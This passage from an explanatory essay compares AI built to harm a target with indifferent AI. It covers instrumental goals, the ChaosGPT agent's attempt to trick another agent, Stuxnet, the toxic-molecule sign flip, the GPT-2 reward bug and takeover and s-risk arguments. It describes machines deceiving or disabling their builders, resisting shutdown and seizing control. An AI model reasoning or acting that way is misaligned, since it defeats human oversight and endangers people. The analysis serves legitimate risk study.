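Bargaining fails for a similar reason. The villagers will accept only a deal that leaves them better off, and any such deal lowers the score −*w*. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other side's loss. The ransom program described earlier is easier to bargain with, because a payment meets its goal.

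People outside the target group can bargain with the hostile machine. It is indifferent to the inhabitants of the next valley, so it could agree to leave them alone if they revealed where the villagers had gone. The paperclip maximiser threatens everyone, so everyone has an interest in stopping it. When a hostile machine has a narrow target, most people may be able to protect themselves by helping it harm that target.

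When people explain what matters to them, they could also help the hostile machine harm them. If the villagers complain that blasting has spoiled their wells, the copper machine's owners can add clean water to its score, but the hostile machine could use the same complaint to find more wells to spoil. Medical records, diaries and pleas for mercy would all improve its estimate of *w*. The villagers would have a reason to hide what hurts them and complain about things that don't, a tactic similar to the poker player's bluff that Wiener associated with his Manichaean devil.

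An indifferent machine might also study people's values, for instance to work out how to threaten someone who is about to switch it off. It would have no use for that knowledge once people could no longer obstruct it.

### Harmful goals lead to the same instrumental goals

Omohundro's argument about the chess robot also applies to a machine built to harm a specific target. The machine cannot harm its target once someone has switched it off, so it has the same reason as the chess robot to stay on. Money, computing power and better technology would help it reach a target that is far away or well protected.

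The hostile machine would also have a reason to protect its goal, even from its builder. Suppose a man builds it to ruin a business rival, then makes peace and tries to cancel the project. Cancelling it would let the rival recover, so the machine would have a reason to deceive or disable its builder, although it isn't hostile to him.

The same pressure can lead a system to attack people other than its target. In the earlier table of four outcomes, a system with the score −*w* gave the same rating to C, in which everyone suffers, and D, in which only the target does, because the target's welfare is −100 in both. Now suppose that an attack on the target alone has a 10% chance of being stopped, which would restore the target's welfare to +100, and that nobody could stop the system once it controlled everyone.

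| Plan | Chance that someone stops it | Target's expected welfare | System's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm the target alone | 10% | 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 100 = −80 | 80 |
| Control everyone | 0% | −100 | 100 |

The system now takes control of everyone to gain 20 points. It gets nothing from the suffering of people outside the target group, who matter to it only because some might try to rescue the target.

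This result depends on the system being able to take control. If an attempt to control everyone had a 60% chance of failing, with the same consequence for the target, the broad plan would score −20 and the system would do better attacking only the target. The broad plan is better only when it is less likely to fail than the narrow one. A weak hostile system may therefore attack only its target, while a more capable later version with the same goal may try to control everyone.

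Adding everyone else's welfare to the score at full weight still protects them, since the narrow plan then scores 180 and the broad plan 0. But suppose the builder cares about other people much less than he hates the target, and gives their welfare a weight of *k*. The narrow plan then scores 80 + 100*k* and the broad plan 100 − 100*k*, so the narrow plan wins only if *k* is above 0.1. With these outcomes, *k* must exceed the chance that someone stops the narrow attack. If the target found better defenders and that chance rose to 30%, a weight of 0.2 would no longer protect other people.

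Limiting what a system can do is more dependable than adjusting the weights in its score. A machine that can only jam one kind of lock cannot take control of everyone, whatever its score rewards. Even when a system has no plan for a takeover, a narrow target limits the damage only if the means are narrow too. An attack that cuts off a district's electricity to hurt one resident also cuts it off at the clinic next door.

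The real systems that come closest to this description have each had only some of its parts. Their limits strongly affected how much damage they did.

### A drug-design model with one sign changed

A model of how to cause harm can exist without any machine that acts on it. Sean Ekins runs Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that uses AI to look for new medicines. His paper *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* describes what happened after the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to discuss how someone might misuse such tools. He and his colleagues had never considered the question.

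The company had a program that generates molecules and scores them, using machine-learning models to predict how each would behave in the body. The score normally goes up for a useful effect and down for toxicity. For the conference, Ekins, Fabio Urbina and their colleagues made it go up for both. In less than six hours, the program generated about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and the models predicted that some of the new ones would be even more toxic.

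The company had developed its model of what harms people over years of work on keeping medicines safe, and the experiment required little more than using that model to seek harmful molecules instead of avoiding them. Stańczak and Niazi (2026) write in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* that methods of this kind are "indifferent to the sign of the objective they optimise". They add that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software and how many candidates it would then find. It did not show that the molecules were as toxic as predicted, because nobody tested them.

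A program that searches a huge number of molecules for the highest predicted toxicity will tend to find both molecules that really are very toxic and molecules whose toxicity the model overestimates. The top of the ranking therefore probably contains more errors than a random sample would.

Ekins and Urbina wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line, and decided not to narrow down the list or test anything on it, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They left details out of their 2022 paper, and Ekins recalled that the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. The team made none of the molecules. But King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reported the team's warning that many companies make molecules to order and that few checks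 would prevent one from making a new poison.

Von Csefalvay (2022), one of the critics, agreed in *A different shade of grey* that reversing the score was easy and thought that anyone in the field already knew it. He disputed that it brought a weapon much closer. The models can't reliably tell whether a molecule is practical to make in quantity, and many promising drugs fail at that point or don't work as predicted. A weapon also needs physical properties unrelated to how poisonous it is. A government willing to break international law has little need for a new nerve agent, since the old ones are deadly enough and existing antidotes would work about as well against new ones of the same type.

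Other outside experts were divided. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. Elana Fertig, a computational cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought a quick supply of candidates could still speed up the work.

von Csefalvay has the better of the argument about weapons as things stood in 2022, because the experiment skipped every difficult step after choosing a molecule. His objection does not touch the narrower finding that a model made for safety becomes a model of harm when someone changes a sign. It also depends on the later steps remaining difficult. A hostile optimiser that could plan experiments and arrange for other people to carry them out would not necessarily stop at a list.

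### A worm that spread widely and attacked one kind of plant

Unlike the drug-design program, Stuxnet could recognise its target. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and its target was the equipment at Natanz, an Iranian plant where fast-spinning centrifuges enrich uranium. Stuxnet interfered with the industrial controllers that run the centrifuges so that the centrifuges would damage themselves.

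Stuxnet's code shows what the attackers were trying to do more clearly than what they achieved, and accounts of its success differ. Smithsonian magazine's *Richard Clarke on Who Was Behind the Stuxnet Attack* credits the worm with wrecking nearly a thousand centrifuges. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, an analysis of the code and the plant, was more cautious. Nobody had published how many controllers the worm infected, and the problems that international inspectors reported at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

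Stuxnet spread far beyond its target. The security company Symantec traced about 12,000 infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011) reported Symantec's estimate that the worm had infected more than 100,000 computers by the end of September 2010, over 60,000 of them in Iran. Tens of thousands were therefore in other countries.

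The worm did not damage most of those computers. Richard Clarke, a former counterterrorism adviser to three American presidents, told Smithsonian magazine that the worm ran a series of checks on each new computer and did nothing unless it found the right industrial equipment. ABC News (2011) reported that computers in Pakistan, India, Indonesia and the United States carried the worm without being damaged.

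Stuxnet's designers also included an instruction for it to shut itself down after a certain date. According to ABC News, this did not work, apparently because they had put more care into the attack than into containing it. Clarke suggested that many infected computers had the wrong date on their clocks. The attempt to limit the worm's spread therefore failed, and the damage stayed narrow because of the limits on what the worm would do on the computers it reached.

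Federal News Network's *Stuxnet ‘responsible’ cyber attack* reported that Colonel Gary Brown, the top lawyer at US Cyber Command, considered Stuxnet a model of how to conduct a cyber attack responsibly because it was so narrowly aimed. Clarke took the narrow targeting as evidence that American government lawyers had reviewed the attack. He said he believed the United States was responsible, which would mean Brown was praising his own side's work. The White House declined to comment.

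Langner thought it naive to take comfort from the narrow target. Although the attack was specific to one plant, its tactics were generic, and he counted roughly 30 countries with offensive cyber programmes that could learn from them. Clarke pointed out that anyone with a copy could take it apart and change it. Whoever wrote this version chose to include checks that protected other people's computers, and the next author could remove them.

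Stuxnet also could not plan. It could not conclude, as the system in the table might, that controlling Iran's electricity grid would make its attack on the centrifuges more reliable. Its persistence came from the human attackers, who had to prepare another approach themselves when one did not satisfy them. Symantec found that they attacked one of the five organisations twice and another three times between June 2009 and May 2010.

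### An agent with orders to destroy humanity

In April 2023 somebody told an AI system called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reported that its goals also included establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The user chose a setting meant to keep it running until it achieved them. ChaosGPT was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model break a goal into steps and carry them out in turn. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the underlying model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

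ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapon ever made, found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb tested in 1961, and decided to tweet about it to attract followers. It started a second AI agent to help with research, but that agent refused because it was concerned only with peace. ChaosGPT planned to trick the agent into ignoring its instructions, failed, and went back to searching the web. When Vice reported on it, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

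ChaosGPT's user put dominance and immortality on its list of goals, so they are weak evidence of instrumental convergence. The attempt to deceive the other agent is slightly better evidence because nobody had specifically asked for it, though the model may have been imitating fiction here too.

It's also doubtful that ChaosGPT had a hostile goal in the relevant sense. Its instructions included a sentence stating the goal, and its model wrote text to fit that sentence. Nothing in the program estimated how humanity was doing or checked whether a tweet had made things worse. Of the three parts, it had a target that was hard to miss and instructions to keep going, but no usable model of harm.

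According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, ChaosGPT caused no harm because it had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate dangerous weapons. The newsletter still described the episode as worrying, because if someone eventually builds an AI that can cause severe harm, one person will be enough to order it to do so, however many others would refuse.

ChaosGPT's failure is poor evidence about what a later model would do with the same instructions, because it relied on GPT-3.5 and Auto-GPT, which were weak even by the standards of the following year. By late 2025, spies were using AI agents to do much of the work of hacking into other organisations' computers. The episode does show that someone was willing to give an AI such instructions, even if only to make a video.

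### Weapons that select their own targets

Armed forces routinely build machines to do deliberate harm. Some are autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Such weapons predate modern AI. Since the 1990s Israel has made the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives into their source. Many warships carry guns that can detect incoming missiles and fire on them automatically.

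These weapons recognise their targets well but have almost no other information about them. The Harpy searches for a radar signal, and its instructions don't mention the people who operate the radar. The crew may escape by switching the radar off. If they leave it running and walk away, the drone destroys an empty station and has still done its job. By the earlier test for hostility, the Harpy isn't hostile to the crew, even though its makers expect it to kill people. The commanders who launch it are the hostile ones, and only they can decide to send another.

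Weapons that recognise vehicles or people from camera images are closer to a machine that targets humans. The best-known report of their use came from the United Nations' panel of experts on Libya in 2021. It said that in 2020, forces allied with the government in Tripoli had hunted down retreating fighters with drones and other weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2. According to the panel, these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone without a person's approval, and the manufacturer later said that an operator has to authorise each attack.

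The war in Ukraine has provided many more examples, most of them only partly autonomous. Both sides have used drones on which a pilot picks a target and software steers the last part of the flight, so jamming the radio link no longer saves the target. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine is not an independent source on Russian weapons, and such claims are hard to confirm. Many of these drones can fly with or without a pilot, and the wreckage may not reveal whether a person or software made the final choice.

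As of 2026, weapons that select radars and missiles as targets have a long, well-documented history. There is less evidence of weapons selecting people to kill, and it is more disputed. Governments are still arguing about what the law should require of weapons that select their own targets.

So far, each of these drones has been able to do only limited damage because it carries a single warhead and limited fuel, and searches an area that somebody has chosen. These limits don't make it better at recognizing targets. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank kills the farmer, though it can make that mistake only once. Ten thousand drones with the same software could repeat the error wherever there are tractors.

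## How much worse can deliberate harm be for its target?

In the earlier table of four outcomes, which used invented numbers, the paperclip maximiser killed everyone quickly, while the machine that minimised welfare kept everyone alive in misery. A real indifferent machine might instead leave people alone because sparing them would use almost none of its resources, which would make deliberate harm far worse by comparison. But if it had a use for their suffering, its victims could fare little better than those of a machine built to hurt them.

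### Would an indifferent machine spare people?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent superintelligence could take both the Earth and the asteroids, in answer to the common objection that it could mine asteroids instead. It would gain energy by harvesting Earth's living things if they contain more than it takes to collect them. He recalled, from a calculation he hadn't checked in years, that burning a square metre of living matter gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The machine might also kill people indirectly, by enclosing the Sun to collect its light, which would freeze the Earth.

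Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* calculates how much solar energy a superintelligence would give up by sparing Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so a machine that left a gap of that size in its solar collectors would lose that share of its energy. The same share of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which Yudkowsky put at $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but he won't unless he wants to.

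Perhaps humanity could buy its sunlight. Under the economic law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while the other needs 10 hours for either batch. Each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, they work 26 and 50 hours. If the first country trades 30 buns for 15 of the second's hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours.

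But the law compares trading only with staying apart, not with taking the other side's land, and it doesn't guarantee that the weaker side's work will cover its upkeep. A horse could still pull a cart after the car arrived, but its work no longer always covered the price of its hay. Soares observed that the remaining horses are kept because some people enjoy having them. He thought a capable enough machine would gain more by rearranging people's atoms into a more useful trading partner.

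Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He agreed that an AI takeover could well kill billions of people, but he thought Soares had the wrong explanation. He estimated that killing everyone would gain a machine between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. For the machine, the main drawback of sparing people would be delay, since it would have to build its industry more slowly to keep the Earth habitable. He guessed that the delay would be more like a month than a year.

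When sparing people takes so few resources, even a very weak preference about them could determine what happens. Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People willingly spend far more than that to protect the environment, treat fictional characters well and respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thought it rash to assume that an AI would have no such preferences about the civilisation that made it.

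Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. He believed that getting an AI to care even a little is almost as hard as getting it to fully share human values. He also doubted that an AI that cared a little would keep people as they are. Someone who loves wilderness might redesign it so that animals no longer suffer, and an AI that liked something about humanity might similarly replace people with an improved imitation.

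Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less than their tone suggests. Christiano accepted that a machine with no preference at all about people might kill them for resources, though he thought other causes of death more likely. Yudkowsky wrote that the comparison with Arnault refutes only the idea that the size of the Solar System protects people. Keeping every living person's body running takes about 800 gigawatts, at 100 watts each, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A machine that wanted to supply that power would not need a large Solar System to do it. They disagree about whether the machines people build will be completely indifferent.

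### An illustration of very weak preferences

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine controls a billion units of resources, and that keeping people alive uses one unit whether they are happy or miserable.

| What the machine does | Units left for paperclips | People's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone | 1,000,000,000 | 0 |
| Lets people live well | 999,999,999 | +1 |
| Keeps people alive in misery | 999,999,999 | −1 |

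The machine's score is the number of units left for paperclips plus *k* times people's welfare. If *k* is 0, the machine kills everyone, because that saves one unit. If *k* is 10, it lets people live well, and if *k* is −10, it keeps them in misery. It scores 1,000,000,009 in both cases, and people's fate depends on a preference worth a hundred-millionth of the machine's resources.

Christiano is hopeful because keeping people alive would take few of a machine's resources, but this also means that cruelty would take few. A machine could therefore be a paperclip maximiser in nearly every respect and still ruin people's lives because of a slight dislike. It would use resources to keep them alive only if it preferred them to suffer, because if it merely preferred them dead, it would kill them.

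The machine also kills everyone when *k* is 0.01, even though it then cares about people a little. A commenter raised this problem with *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay whose argument resembles Christiano's. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of his fruit budget on apples. A billionth of everything a machine could reach might be a galaxy, and to spare people the machine would have to want them alive more than it wanted that galaxy.

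The essay's author replied that "slight" caring meant a willingness to give up that share of resources, and pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. That is true of people, for whom the billionth galaxy would hardly matter. A machine's weak preference for keeping people alive can also outweigh the gain of another galaxy if each one matters less to it than the one before, but the preference has to be strong if every galaxy counts as much as the first. Another commenter thought it implausible that a superintelligence would lose interest in very large numbers as people do.

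Even a machine willing to accept some loss to spare people might not spare them. It might be in too much of a hurry to accept a month's delay, or it might never get round to something so minor. Competition between machines would make it less likely to spare them. A single machine in control of everything could wait a month and lose almost nothing, but one of several rivals might lose much of what it stood to gain if it waited a few days. Christiano considered war between AI systems the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover.

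The essay's rough guess is that a takeover by AI systems acting against their developers' intentions would kill about half of the people alive, with a one-in-four chance of killing everyone. Its author called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. People counted as survivors could be living in a shelter while the oceans boil. The argument gives a good reason to doubt that an indifferent AI would certainly kill everyone, but it doesn't show that people would keep anything like their present lives.

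### When suffering is useful

An indifferent machine can also do worse than kill people. The earlier table assumed that a life can be worse than no life, and some evidence suggests that people think so. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom considered being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed worse than death. The patients were judging these conditions in advance, and people may adapt better than they expect. But in countries that allow voluntary euthanasia, some people living with such conditions have chosen to die.

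Sotala and Gloor apply the same idea to whole civilisations. They define an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. A machine could cause such suffering without being hostile to anyone. Animals evolved to feel pain because it steers them away from damage, and a superintelligence that needed huge numbers of robots or software assistants might build them to feel something similar if that was the most efficient way to make them work.

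An indifferent AI might have less reason to make its workers happy than to make them afraid or angry. On one psychological theory that Sotala and Gloor discuss, fear and anger prompt responses to specific problems, while joy encourages people to play, explore and make friends, which builds abilities and relationships they can use later. A worker whose owner supplies everything it needs has little need for friends. The result could be a vast population that often suffers and rarely enjoys anything.

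The victims would be software rather than people, so the danger depends on whether software can suffer, which nobody knows. If suffering requires something elaborate, such as a particular kind of self-awareness, a machine is less likely to cause it by accident. If very simple programs can suffer, a machine that doesn't avoid causing suffering could cause an enormous amount of it.

In the second possibility, which Bostrom called "mind crime", a superintelligence trying to understand human psychology might simulate people in enough detail for the simulations to be conscious. It could put them through many situations, record their reactions and then delete them. It might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth to find out how often intelligence arises, and so repeat the suffering of every animal in that history.

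### Three ways to get suffering on a vast scale

In *A typology of s-risks* (2018), Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering sorted such dangers into three types by their cause.

| Type | Cause of the suffering | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental | An agent pursues some other goal and either doesn't care about the suffering or won't pay to avoid it | Farming or industry that hurts sentient creatures; experiments on simulated minds; violent games with characters that can feel |
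| Agential | An agent wants to cause harm | Sadism; hatred of another group; revenge; threats during a war |
| Natural | Nature produces the suffering without any powerful agent | Wild animals on many planets |

Baumann uses factory farming as his model for the incidental type. Farmers keep animals in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to produce meat, and most of them would presumably welcome an equally cheap way that didn't hurt the animals. Baumann doesn't count present-day farming as an s-risk, because the suffering would have to grow by several orders of magnitude to qualify. He worries least about the natural type, since there is no sign of life elsewhere and little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. If people spread wild animals to other planets, he would count the animals' suffering there as incidental.

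"Agential" is slightly broader than "hostile" as defined earlier. Baumann includes agents that threaten to bring about the worst possible outcome to make an enemy yield. Such an agent resembles the ransom program, because the suffering is only a means. The outcome may still be as bad for the victims if the enemy refuses and the agent carries out the threat to protect its reputation.

Baumann calls his examples informed guesses, and the known dangers might be a small part of the total. His division is still useful because the types of suffering would end in different ways. Sotala and Gloor mention an argument that people who cause suffering are usually lazy rather than evil. If growing meat from cells became cheaper than raising animals, producers would abandon factory farms to save money, even if no one became kinder. A cheaper method can end incidental suffering, but it gives someone who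 wants the suffering no reason to stop.

### Keeping victims alive costs something

Captives need food, air and guards, and simulated people need computing power. A paperclip maximiser will provide these only as long as doing so gains it more paperclips than it gives up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it keeps a thousand people for experiments, using resources that could have made 10 paperclips a year. What it learns from them lets it make 40 extra paperclips in the first year, 20 in the second and 5 in the third.

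| Year | Cost of keeping the captives | Value of what the machine learns | Net gain in paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | −5 |

Suppose an indifferent machine holds people captive for a two-year experiment. When the experiment ends, it kills them or lets them go, whichever costs less. A machine with the score −*w*, where *w* is the captives' welfare, doesn't need to learn anything from them. Its score rises as their welfare falls, so it keeps paying to make them suffer year after year. It would also pay for doctors, because a captive who dies can't suffer any more.

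An indifferent machine experimenting on captives would cause only as much pain as the experiment needed, and would sedate them if their struggling spoiled the measurements, whereas a hostile machine would look for whatever hurt most. The indifferent machine would have no reason to invent the technologies that Sotala and Gloor say could serve people who wanted to be cruel, such as ways to keep criminals alive indefinitely to punish them, or to heal every injury so that the victim can be injured again.

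A hostile machine would also have a reason to prevent people from adapting to hardship. Sotala and Gloor cite research on slum dwellers, who were less satisfied with their lives than richer people but more satisfied than outsiders might expect. One woman who had lost two daughters still took joy in her surviving son, who was about to start work at a bakery, and was glad of her marriage and her daily prayers. She kept those consolations because nobody was trying to take them away. A machine with the score −*w* and a good model of her welfare would learn how much her son mattered to her and would have a reason to take him from her.

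The number of victims might grow as well. If the score counts the suffering of every mind of a certain kind, the machine can raise it by creating more such minds and making them miserable. Sotala and Gloor quote an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If the score covers only a list of named people, the machine has no reason to create others, unless a copy of a person counts as that person.

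Deliberate cruelty does not necessarily cause more suffering in total than indifference. According to Sotala and Gloor, people slaughtered about 68 billion animals in 2012, and they did it for food. Indifferent institutions can also command far more resources than sadists, who have to hide from the police. The argument about upkeep supports only the claim that, if two machines have the same power over the same people, the hostile one will seek out the worst outcomes for them, while the indifferent one will cause such outcomes incidentally, and only if it has a use for those people.

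### A random push and an aimed one

A simple geometric model illustrates how much aim can matter. Suppose that *n* independent numbers describe the world and that the target's welfare rises and falls with only one of them. A machine can make a change of size 1 in any direction. The hostile machine uses the whole change to reduce that one number, which lowers the target's welfare by 1.

An indifferent machine's push is unrelated to the target, so we can treat its direction as random. The push has one component for each of the *n* numbers, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of the components add up to 1. No number is special, so each square is 1/*n* on average, and a typical component is about 1/√*n* in size. With 100 numbers, the push typically changes the target's welfare by about 0.1, a tenth of what the hostile machine achieves. The push is as likely to help as to harm, so the average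 change over many pushes is zero.

Indifference alone gives no reason to expect harm. It becomes harmful when the machine and the target compete for resources. Suppose the 100 numbers are the tonnes of water available for 100 different uses, starting at one tonne each. The machine wants all the water for one use that has no value to the target, so it will take the other 99 tonnes. The target is certain to lose its water, just as the hospitals lost their electricity.

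The random push is also too optimistic because it treats welfare as a slope, on which a step in one direction helps as much as a step in the other hurts. People's survival depends on many things that are already near the right level, such as temperature and the amount of oxygen in the air, and a large change in either direction can kill. Sotala and Gloor make a similar point with the opening of *Anna Karenina*, which says that all happy families are alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. When many things have to go right at once, a random change is likely to make matters worse.

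Competition and fragile conditions can therefore deprive people of everything they need, until they die. Once the target has no water, the indifferent machine has nothing more to take from it. The hostile machine, however, could use the 99 tonnes it has collected to keep the target alive and make its life worse.

### "Almost as dangerous"

Writers on AI disagree about how much this difference matters. The Alignment Forum entry on the paperclip maximiser concludes that an AI without a specific goal of being good to people would be "almost as dangerous" as one designed to be malevolent. Yampolskiy considered deliberate malevolence the most dangerous case. Part of the disagreement is about words, since his "malevolent" covers more than hostile goals, and "dangerous" can refer to how likely a disaster is as well as how bad. But people who agreed on the words and the facts could still disagree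 because they count losses differently.

The Alignment Forum entry measures danger by how much of humanity's potential a machine would destroy. By that measure, extinction is close to the worst possible result, so a hostile machine can do little more harm than an indifferent one that kills everyone. Someone who measures danger by suffering will consider a future full of misery far worse than one with nobody in it.

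Sotala and Gloor use a simple scheme in which a happy life counts as +1, a miserable life as −1 and no life as 0. Suppose a good future would contain 10²⁰ happy people, including the roughly 8 billion alive now, and a hostile machine would create the same number of miserable ones.

| Way of counting | Loss if everyone dies | Loss if 10²⁰ people live in misery | How many times worse misery is |
|---|---|---|---|
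| All possible lives count, and misery is as bad as happiness is good | 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 |
| The same, but each miserable life counts as −100 | 10²⁰ | 1.01 × 10²² | 101 |
| Happy lives count only for people already alive; miserable lives always count | 8 × 10⁹ | about 10²⁰ | about 12.5 billion |

The first row is roughly the view of classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. For them, the worst future is only twice as great a loss as extinction. If the hostile machine made only today's 8 billion people miserable and prevented any more births, the loss would be almost exactly the same as from extinction, because nearly all of it would come from happy people never being born. On this view, the Alignment Forum entry is about right.

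The third row follows what the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. On this view, extinction is a disaster for the people it kills but no loss to people who never come to exist. Some philosophers go further, holding that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, in which case no number belongs in the last column.

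None of these positions is eccentric, but each has a difficulty. Someone who accepts the first row may have to welcome a future in which billions suffer horribly, provided that enough other people are happy. Someone who accepts the third has to explain why the loss of every future generation would not itself be bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that people who are unsure which view is right still have reason to work against s-risks, because nearly every view condemns extreme suffering. It also thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction, which matters a great deal to anyone who weighs outcomes as the first row does.

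Incompetence might seem to protect people from a hostile machine. A builder who tries to create a kind machine and gets its goal slightly wrong may lose nearly everything of value. By the same reasoning, the same kind of error in a machine meant to be cruel might make it harmless, or at least make the harm quick.

But a failed attempt to build a cruel AI need not be like a failed attempt to build a benevolent one. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises the possibility that a very good future requires many conditions to hold together, while a huge increase in suffering is a relatively simple condition. If so, a botched attempt at cruelty could still cause a great deal of suffering. For example, if a builder wants his enemies to live in fear and his machine misjudges what frightens them, it still spends its resources on hurting them, perhaps in ways he would not have wanted.

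That argument depends on what kind of mistake the builder makes. The machine that measured the villagers' welfare by their bank balances would leave them poor but otherwise unharmed. A builder who asked for fear and accidentally rewarded a fast heartbeat might get a machine that keeps isolated hearts beating fast in laboratory dishes. A mistake protects people much more when it makes the score independent of what they feel than when the machine still tracks their suffering and only gets the details wrong.

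Suppose a machine hostile only to the thousand villagers makes them miserable for life and leaves everyone else alone. With misery at −1, the total loss is 2,000, far less than if a paperclip maximiser killed all 8 billion people. But each villager loses 2 under the hostile machine and 1 under the paperclip maximiser. If misery counts as −100, each villager's loss under the hostile machine rises to 101. Everyone outside the village has reason to prefer the hostile machine, unless it finds that controlling them would help it keep hold of the villagers.

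## Can an AI come to aim at harm when nobody intended it?

The hostile machines described so far had builders who wanted somebody to suffer. An AI could also acquire a hostile goal by accident. A coding error might reverse the score it is trained on, a small amount of bad training might make it behave harmfully in general, or competition with other agents might reward it for hurting them. Coding errors and bad training have already produced something like a hostile goal in language models, but the argument about competition is still mostly theoretical.

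### A bug that reversed a score

One well-documented accident happened at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Its researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful style. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. People looked at four continuations of a passage and picked the best. A second program, called a reward model, was trained on a few thousand of these choices to predict how highly people would rate new text. The researchers then trained GPT-2 to write text with higher predicted ratings.

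Predicted ratings alone would have been a bad guide, because GPT-2 could have drifted into nonsense that the reward model happened to rate highly. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for unnatural text, which gave the score

*R* = *r* − β log(π/ρ).

*r* is the predicted rating, π is the probability that the model in training gives to the text, and ρ is the probability that the model gave it before this training. The penalty is large for text that the new model is likely to write but the old one would hardly ever have written. The number β sets the penalty's weight.

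A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward. According to Ziegler and colleagues, this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Their account makes sense if "the reward" means the whole score. If the penalty is *k*, the intended score is *r* − *k*. Reversing the whole score gives −*r* + *k*, which rewards unnatural text as well as low ratings, and the easiest way to raise *k* is to write gibberish. A second reversal inside the score makes *k* a deduction again, giving −*r* − *k*. The numbers below are invented.

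| Text | Rating *r* | Penalty *k* | Intended score, *r* − *k* | Whole score reversed, −*r* + *k* | Score with the bug, −*r* − *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and cheerful | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Fluent and obscene | −5 | 2 | −7 | 7 | 3 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 40 | −41 | 41 | −39 |

The last score is highest for text that people hate but that the old model could plausibly have written. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after the training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a training run, as workers in a Toyota factory can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

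The result was offensive rather than dangerous, since GPT-2 could only write text and had no plans. But the researchers were trying to teach it what people like, and one mistake made the same training push it toward what the raters disliked. This reversal was an accident, whereas the drug-design team described earlier had to reverse its toxicity score on purpose.

### Why an AI that knows human values is close to one that violates them

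A model of what people like is also a model of what they dislike. Suppose engineers gave an AI a score, *V*, that captured everything people value. The worst future people could suffer would have the lowest score, and reversing the sign of *V* would make that future the AI's goal.

Yudkowsky calls a risk hyperexistential if the outcome would be worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He proposed that a powerful AI's design should be far from any design that would lead to such an outcome, so that no single error could turn one into the other. A paperclip maximiser passes this test because, if an error reversed the sign of its goal, it would try to rid the universe of paperclips. It might kill people who make them, but it would have no reason to torment anyone.

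Yudkowsky thought engineers could keep AI designs well away from those that would cause fates worse than death, but not from those that would cause ordinary extinction. An AI powerful enough to save the world could probably destroy it if someone removed its limits, so every such design is close to a deadly one. Engineers can then only try to prevent the errors, just as the makers of a calculator that adds 17 and 17 don't worry that a very similar calculator would answer −34. Far fewer AI designs would lead to fates worse than death, because most simple goals would lead an AI only to kill people. Yudkowsky thought this made such fates practical to guard against, and that they were bad enough to justify the effort even if their probability was tiny.

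### A dummy worst outcome

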